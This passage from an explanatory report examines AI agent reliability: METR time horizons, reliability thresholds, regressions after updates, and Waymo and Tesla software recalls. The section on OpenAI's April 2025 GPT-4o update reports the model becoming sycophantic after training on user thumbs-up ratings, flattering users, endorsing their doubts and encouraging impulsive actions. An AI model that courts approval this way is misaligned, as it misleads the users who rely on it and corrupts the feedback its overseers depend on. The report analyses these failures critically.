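Another way to relate capability to reliability is to fix a success rate and measure how long a task an agent can complete at that rate. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, does this for software work in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

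GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% length of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% length was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform*, a forum post from the time. The 50% length was therefore more than five times the 80% length, within the four- to sixfold range measured for earlier agents.

The 50% lengths have since grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had already acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that few tasks were left that such models couldn't do. By May the figure for the leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, was about 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

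Those are lengths at which an agent fails half the time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, notes that the lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time are much shorter, and that nobody has measured the lengths for 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% length would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% lengths have grown at similar rates, METR expects the 99% length to do the same.

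If that is right, it is good evidence that improving capability also improves reliability to some extent. An agent whose 80% length has grown from 25 minutes to an hour now completes 25-minute tasks more than 80% of the time, even if nobody tried to make it more reliable on them. But a rising success rate does not show what kind of failures remain. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest, which are the only ones that would need checking every time.

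Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% length falls between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small difference in success rate can change the estimate substantially.

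In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on a new round of METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The tests included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

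Progress in real workplaces may be even slower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own use of AI. Between June and October, the length of real internal tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. The data cover only one company over four months, but a developer who wants to know how reliably an agent will handle refunds should still put little weight on how fast it is improving at programming.

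### Requirements that rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues propose that the reliability required of an agent should depend on how much it does without a person's approval. A coding assistant can be inconsistent and still popular because a programmer reads its suggestions before using them. They recommend that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a supervised trial, much as an aircraft system needs certification before it enters service.

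Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted in March to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argues that autonomous work in areas such as critical infrastructure will probably need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, which no agent then came close to. It also recommends repeating reliability tests at regular intervals, because an update can make an agent less reliable without lowering its accuracy.

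If the refund shop's agent is right 99% of the time and its reviewer catches nine in ten of the errors before payment, one refund in 1,000 goes out wrong. To dismiss the reviewer without letting more errors through, the shop needs an agent that is right 99.9% of the time. On the growth curve from weapons testing, with an exponent of 0.4, that tenfold reduction in errors takes about 316 times as much testing. The reviewer may catch fewer errors than this assumes, though, because people tend to trust fluent answers, and someone who has approved 99 correct refunds in a row may not read the hundredth closely. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, one refund in 200 goes out wrong.

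The shop could let the agent pay refunds only when it is confident and send the other cases to staff. How well this works depends on the agent's discrimination. Suppose the agent gets 800 of 1,000 requests right, and the shop automates the 500 the agent is most confident about. None of those 500 would be wrong if discrimination were perfect, but about 100 would be if there were none, the same 20% as across all 1,000 requests. On τ-bench, most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested discriminated no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. For now, the shop would do better to divide the work by something it can observe itself, such as the size of the refund or the age of the order.

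How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on the consequences of its failures, not only on its autonomy. An agent that sorts holiday photos unsupervised can be allowed to fail far more often than one that drafts bank transfers for a clerk to approve. Princeton University's filing accordingly sets a higher requirement for a chatbot that handles payments than for an internal research assistant. Aviation applies the same principle more strictly, limiting the probability of each kind of failure, with lower limits for failures that have worse consequences.

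The highest thresholds also take a very large number of tests to check. To confirm a failure rate below one in 100,000, the shop would need to run about 300,000 test refunds without a failure for each new model. Few developers will do that for every upgrade. They can more easily limit what the agent may do on its own and relax the limits as it builds a record on real cases. A new model should start again with less autonomy, even if it scores higher on every benchmark.

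## Two updates that made AI assistants worse: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

A developer can test an update carefully and still make the product worse. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic did it in March and April 2026 with Claude Code. Both companies could undo the changes quickly once they knew what was wrong, but finding out took longer.

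### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

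The new version was *sycophantic*: it tried too hard to please. Besides praising users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account is more useful because it also explains why the checks before release failed.

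The update generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B trial, which compares a small group of users given the new version with everyone else, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and some of its researchers were studying related problems.

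OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because its results were good, despite the vague doubts of a few experts. The A/B trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it measured whether users approved of the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to win that approval. A flattering model would score well on both the trial and the reward signal.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

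OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to the process and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers before some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done with this one.

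### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traced weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the company's models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that at medium effort the model was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less capable. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

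On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that contained a caching bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to its reasons for each edit. The change was meant to make sessions cheaper to resume after an hour's break by clearing the old reasoning once, but the bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working without its reasons for what it had done, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

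On 16 April, Anthropic tried to make the new Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy by adding an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April after further tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

### Why reviews, tests and staff use missed them

The caching fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which Anthropic called a corner case. But Willison (2026), a programmer commenting on the postmortem in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones, and had 11 of them open at the time. Testers tend to start new sessions, so they can easily miss a fault that some users encounter every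 day.

Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Many staff were using a version for testing new features rather than the one customers had.

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks, but the tests covered too little. It found the drop in quality only when it used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions one at a time to see what each did. Testing of the effort setting did show a small loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.

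Diagnosis was harder still because the lower effort setting and the caching fault were both active from 26 March to 7 April. They affected different users in different ways, so complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The caching fault remained for three days after Anthropic restored the effort setting, so anyone who checked whether complaints had stopped might have concluded that the effort setting was not to blame. OpenAI had a similar problem within a single update. Testing each change alone doesn't show how they interact, and even five changes can be combined in 32 ways.

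The software around a model can change very quickly. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, another coding agent, with the same model. The releases solved between 23% and 39% of 50 programming tasks, with no significant upward trend. Chance probably explains a good part of that variation, since the researchers ran each task only twice per release. The rise in the use of *tokens*, the units of text that a model processes, is clearer. One release used 52% more tokens than the previous day's release and solved no more tasks. Every regression that the researchers examined closely had passed the project's automated checks, which tested whether the software worked but not how well the agent did its job.

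### Quick to reverse, slow to detect

| Fault | Dates | Time live | What took longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 to about 29 April 2025 | About 5 days | Recognising the problem, about 3 days |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 days | Deciding to reverse a deliberate choice |
| Caching fault | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 days | Finding and confirming the cause, over a week |
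| Length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 days | Finding the drop with broader tests |

At least one of the Claude Code faults was live on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April. OpenAI's fault was probably easier to notice, both because it reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days and because a forgetful coding assistant looks much like one struggling with a difficult task.

Suppose the refund shop, which handles about 714 refunds a day, releases an update that makes one more refund in every 100 go wrong. That adds about seven wrong refunds a day, or 107 if the fault lasts 15 days, as the caching fault did. Shortening the rollback from a day to an hour would prevent about seven of them, while noticing the fault a week earlier would prevent 50.

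Even when updates are easy to make, therefore, faults can harm users before anyone knows that an update is needed. The rule for when to stop testing should count this as part of the harm from a fault in use. Ordinary error budgets would have given no warning in either case. Rolling GPT-4o back did not undo decisions that users had already made on its advice.

### Complaints as evidence

Users had noticed the decline in Claude Code long before Anthropic explained it. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, but says they were hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic rejected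 the criticism that it had not been fully open, pointing to the detail in its postmortem.

Some complaints included a lot of evidence. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and concluded that the assistant had begun to edit code before reading enough of it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, her findings fit the causes Anthropic later identified, though the postmortem does not confirm all of them.

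In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team answered a detailed complaint in *Issue*, a thread on the forum Hacker News. He said one suspected change hid the model's reasoning from the screen without affecting the reasoning itself. He may have been right about that change, but the caching fault, which did discard reasoning, had not yet been fixed.

The postmortem came about seven weeks after the first change. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, praises the postmortem's detail but says that during an incident, developers most need to hear that someone is investigating, even before anyone knows the cause. Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains adds that without such notices, developers have to guess whether the fault is in their own code, their instructions, the model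 or the tools.

This criticism seems fair, though Anthropic did tell users when it changed the effort setting. Early notice also helps users detect problems. A user who knows that an update went out on Tuesday can compare Monday's work with Wednesday's and send the developer a useful report. Developers that run agents without supervision need notice even more, because no one is watching when quality falls. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that in automated work a drop may go unnoticed until three tasks later.

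### Soak periods and gradual rollouts

Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the public version, improving its code-review tool, and running broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions. It also found that Claude Opus 4.7 could spot the caching bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 could not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic ran the check on changes it already knew were faulty, so the result doesn't show how often the tool would raise false alarms on ordinary changes.

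Anthropic also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less intelligent. In a *soak period*, a new version runs in limited use for a set time before wider release. In a *gradual rollout*, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and increases that share in steps if nothing goes wrong.

Both work best on faults that take time to show. If the refund shop learns of wrong refunds only when customers complain two weeks later, the faulty update in the example would cause 100 extra wrong refunds before the first complaints, or five if only 5% of customers had the new version.

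Gradual rollouts help less when detection depends on the number of cases. Suppose staff check every refund and the update raises the error rate from 1% to 2%. They need roughly 900 refunds to have about a four-in-five chance of noticing the change, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. A full release would supply that many in just over a day, and a 5% rollout would take 25 days. Either way, about nine extra customers get the wrong refund before the shop knows. The gradual rollout is still safer if a few of those errors could be very expensive, since the shop has longer to notice one and stop, but it also delays every good update.

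Neither method helps if the developer measures the wrong thing. OpenAI first tried its GPT-4o update on a small group, whose approval made the company more confident in a bad release.

### Better on average, worse for some users

A developer may also miss a regression because the update improves performance on average. Suppose the refund shop tests an old and a new agent on the same 1,000 orders.

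| Orders | Number | Old agent correct | New agent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 900 | 810 | 860 |
| Foreign currency | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 920 |

The success rate rises from 90% to 92%, but this average doesn't show that customers who paid in foreign currency now get the wrong refund four times as often.

Researchers studied this problem before today's assistants existed. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients, where the doctor still trusts it. The paper measures an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the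 new version also gets right.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which people decided whether to accept an AI's judgements about defective objects. Players earned four cents for a correct judgement and lost 16 for a wrong one, so they did better if they learned where the AI made mistakes. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced new kinds of mistake, players did worse than they would have with the old version. The researchers also found that developers could train models to avoid new errors, at first with little loss of accuracy.

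### How many right answers updates lose

Recent studies of language models find many such losses, though the number depends heavily on the task. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. On difficult multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5 but missed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions the older model had answered correctly. On school mathematics problems, it missed only 31 (2.6%) of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

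Some of the losses on multiple-choice questions must come from lucky guesses by the old model that the new model did not repeat. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, reduced the effect of luck by asking each model the same 2,000 questions ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. It was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions but reliably worse on 10.3%, and it got notably worse at physics. Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than its predecessor but got worse at law. However, its total number of losses was within the range that chance could produce.

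*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after further training, subtracting the losses expected from guessing. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, it found milder losses, mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally lost less. Knowledge of culture declined most, while mathematics often improved. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that further training could make models fail 6.1% to 16% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

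Commercial models have the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading how well passages answered search queries, then compared the grades with those of human judges. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the humans more often than version 3.1 did, but on 5.7% of passages it was wrong where the older version had been right. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the figure was 28.0%. (Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the older model's correct grades, but their accuracy results add up only if the figures are shares of all grades.) GPT-4o Mini was right on about 58% of passages, so GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of those wrong.

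The regression came from using GPT-5 Mini with instructions written for an older model. With different instructions, it agreed with the human judges more often than its predecessor had, so it is not a worse model in general.

Newer models can also be worse on longer tasks, or in ways that don't show in a total score. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 21.17% of the levels in a set of agent tasks on its first trial, compared with 25.33% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and used over 60% more tokens. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) tested models in conversations where people wanted emotional support. Most model families improved steadily, but GPT-5 was much worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back unwanted advice, a decline that was not visible in its overall score.

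### Comparing answers one by one

Developers can find many of these losses by comparing versions question by question rather than on average. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a test that ignores questions that both versions got right or both got wrong. If an update makes no difference overall, the remaining questions should split about equally between losses and gains.

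Suppose the refund shop keeps 500 old cases, and the old agent gets 450 right while the new one gets 435. If the shop treats these results as two separate samples, a drop that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the shop might ignore it. But if the shop compares the agents case by case and finds that the new one failed 25 cases the old one got right, and got right only 10 that the old one failed, chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. Kübler and colleagues designed this test for changes that make a model cheaper to run, and report that it can detect drops as small as 0.3%, but it should suit other updates too.

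The test shows whether an update is worse overall, so the new agent in the foreign-currency example would pass. To catch that regression, the shop has to look at the lost cases and see what they have in common. It should also run each case several times. In Cacioli's comparison of the two Llama models, a single run missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

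A developer that finds a regression in one kind of task doesn't have to reject the whole update. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of requests that seemed most at risk back to the old model. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of three trials, because it was hard to predict which requests the new model would get wrong, and some that the new model would have answered correctly were sent back. The refund shop's problem is easier because it knows from its tests that foreign-currency orders are at risk and can recognise one before the agent starts work. It can leave those orders with the old agent while the old model remains available.

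## Driverless cars repaired by software update: Waymo and Tesla

The refund shop could keep foreign-currency orders away from a new agent that handled them badly. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, did something similar in November 2026, when it took its cars off US freeways because some had driven into closed lanes. Tesla sells its cars to the public and has mostly repaired its driving software while customers kept using it. Both companies deliver repairs cheaply by *over-the-air update*, through the car's network connection.

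### Two orders of work

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It removes the human driver in a limited area, then widens the area and the range of roads. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that the company had aimed at freeways from the start but did not offer the public driverless rides on them until November 2025. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, said freeway driving was easy to learn but hard to master. One of Waymo's engineering directors added that crashes at higher speeds do more harm, and that roadworks and police activity can be different on freeways. Waymo had therefore put off the driving in which failure would do the most harm. A year later, its cars mishandled both roadworks and police activity.

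Tesla sells a system that attempts to drive on most roads and relies on the customer to watch it and take over. Elon Musk, its chief executive, gave reasons for this in *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016). He argued that partial automation, used correctly, was already safer than a person driving without it, so delaying its release would be wrong. He also expected regulators around the world to want about six billion miles of evidence before approving driverless cars, and customers can accumulate miles much faster than a test fleet.

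Customers also pay for the system while Tesla improves it. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports 1.74 million active subscriptions to the current version, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), 67% more than a year earlier. If every subscriber paid the US price of $99 a month, Tesla would take in about $172 million a month.

Waymo is far ahead of Tesla in driving without a human. The table's fleet figure for Waymo comes from recall filings described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

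| Late 2026 | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | More than 270 million by June | Nearly 2 million by October |
| Driverless vehicles | 4,488 | 811 authorized in Texas |
| Where they carry passengers | City streets in more than a dozen metropolitan areas | Austin, with Dallas planned for November |
| Customers supervising their own cars | None | 1.74 million subscriptions |

In October, Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had a clear path to millions of driverless vehicles. But he also said the main obstacles were still technical, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026), and Tesla still had to extend the service to all hours, faster roads and more kinds of weather. So Tesla, like Waymo, starts driverless service under limited conditions and expands it later, and the companies differ mainly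 in what they sell before removing the driver.

Software updates can't fix inadequate hardware in cars sold before they could drive themselves. In April 2026 Musk acknowledged that millions of Teslas built between early 2019 and early 2023 lack the computers and cameras to drive unsupervised, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Many of their owners had paid thousands of dollars for that ability.

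### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, combines traffic-aware cruise control with Autosteer, which helps with steering. The driver has to stay ready to take over. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer.

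The investigation grew to cover 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the danger was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. Where investigators could tell how drivers responded, 82% had braked less than a second before impact or not at all, even though they had met Tesla's test of whether they were paying attention.

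The fault was therefore in how the car and the driver worked together. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that people could use very freely. Autosteer also switched off when drivers corrected the steering, which discouraged them from staying involved. Tesla needed to harden its checks on the driver. Improving Autosteer's steering might not have helped, because drivers may watch a system less closely the more they trust it.

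Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 to settle the investigation. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Tesla promised more prominent warnings, a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off, and extra checks away from highways and near traffic lights. Tesla also said it would suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

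NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had installed the update on about 90% of the recalled cars by its first report, in May 2024, and on 98.8% by January 2026. Microsoft had done much worse at getting Windows patches installed a decade earlier.

Whether the update worked is less clear. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and worrying results from the agency's preliminary tests. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released further updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why those updates were not part of the recall.

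Twenty crashes among two million cars don't by themselves show that the update failed, because even a good remedy would leave some crashes. Stronger evidence against the update is that investigators could find no difference between the warnings drivers received before and after it, according to Fortune (2024). Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of trying to do as little as possible. More than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

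Tesla also has trouble measuring the effect of its repairs because its cars mostly report crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on. The system did not necessarily cause these crashes, and outsiders lack the details to tell because the federal records are redacted.

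Updates have worked better for milder faults. Tesla's "actually smart summon" feature lets owners move a parked car by phone, and some cars hit gates, garage doors and other parked cars. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2026, after Tesla improved the feature in several updates, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The crashes were rare and happened at low speed, and no one was hurt. Releasing first and patching later suits faults like these, because owners notice the damage and can have it repaired.

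NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving can handle glare, fog and other poor visibility, and whether it warns drivers when it can't. Tesla updated the part of the system that detects such conditions, but the update might have prevented only three of nine crashes, according to CBT News. In March, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to the stage that usually comes before a recall, and it is examining six more incidents (NHTSA, 2026).

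### Waymo's recalls

A carmaker in the United States must file a recall when it finds a safety defect, even if it has already repaired every car. Waymo filed such a recall in May 2025 for a fault that had caused at least seven low-speed crashes into gates, chains and similar barriers. It had finished updating the cars' software the previous December, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of danger, and how far the repair had progressed when the company filed is more informative.

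| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Repair at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | Finished five months earlier |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | More than 3,000 | Finished the previous month |
| Spring 2026 | Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Temporary limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway roadworks | 3,871 | None, so cars stayed off freeways |
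| November 2026 | Mishandling police hand signals | 4,488 | Finished the same month |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None, so cars stayed off freeways |

The school-bus fault came from a feature Waymo designed to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A car would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, detect that it might be in the way, and drive on. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) notes that the recall covered software releases from 20 August 2025 and that Waymo had updated every car by 17 November.

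By late January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 23 violations, some of them after the recall, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta violations happened before August, either the fault was older than the release Waymo identified or there was more than one fault.

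In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair, as it had with Tesla's. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is right, the fault probably took several months longer to fix than the company first thought.

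### Withdrawing a capability until the repair is ready

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road. The company tightened its weather and map restrictions the same day, well before it had a permanent fix, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The restrictions did not require the cars to get better at judging deep water, but they were not enough. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A developer can restrict a capability in this way once it knows in which situations the system fails, even if it doesn't know why.

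In April and May, Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zones, or both. One passenger described a car that sped up among the signs and lights while police chased it. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and filed the recall in June, while its engineers were still working on a fix.

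Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said this came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the incidents in May, according to CBS News.

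Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets on the same day. On 19 November, Waymo filed the recall for closed lanes and said it was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

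Waymo seems to have withdrawn its cars from freeways a little late. AutoSpies counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. A pause on the evening of 6 November would have prevented the last three. Suspending freeway rides is expensive, which gives a company a reason to wait. Koopman told the New York Times that airport trips are a huge part of the value Waymo could gain, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

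Tesla would find it harder than Waymo to withdraw its software from a whole class of roads, because Tesla's customers have paid for the feature, while Waymo owns its cars. Tesla's Autopilot remedy withdraws Autosteer only from individual drivers who misuse it. This annoys fewer people but depends on the same monitoring that was at fault.

After withdrawing a capability, the company must also decide when to restore it. Ordinary freeway miles are little help, since most of them contain no roadworks. To be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes, Waymo would need them to pass about 3,000 closures without entering one. It can seek out closures, and it is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. California wants evidence that the cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

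### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo's overall safety record looks much better than its recalls suggest. The company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) also reports Waymo's figure of a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

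Kusano and other Waymo researchers explained the basic method in an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, published in 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records in the same cities. They included crashes regardless of who was at fault, and adjusted the human rate to match the parts of each city where Waymo drove. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated one-third that people don't report to the police.

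That adjustment favours Waymo, but if the 82% figure includes it, removing it would still leave a reduction of about 74%. Chance is also unlikely to explain the result. If comparable drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, compared with about 194 for Waymo. Random variation in a count of that size would put the reduction between roughly 80% and 85%. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that two independent analyses supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

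Critics mostly dispute what the comparison means. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober person in a new car is a harder standard to beat. Waymo itself used a similar standard after one of its cars hit a child near a Santa Monica school in January 2026. The car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before impact, and Waymo's model predicted that a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo also chooses the method for its published comparisons, although outsiders can check much of the crash data.

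Another objection is that an average is a poor measure of safety in particular kinds of driving. Waymo has driven most of its miles on city streets, so its record is weak evidence about freeways. Koopman and Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a driverless car must also respect legal and ethical limits, whatever its average risk. Illegally passing a school bus does not affect Waymo's injury rate if nobody is hit, and none of the closed-lane incidents affected it either.

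The data are good evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymos on city streets prevents injuries. California was still right to treat repeated trips through roadworks as dangerous before any worker was hurt, because a good average safety record can justify running the service as a whole without justifying everything the cars do.

### Why proof about deaths is slow

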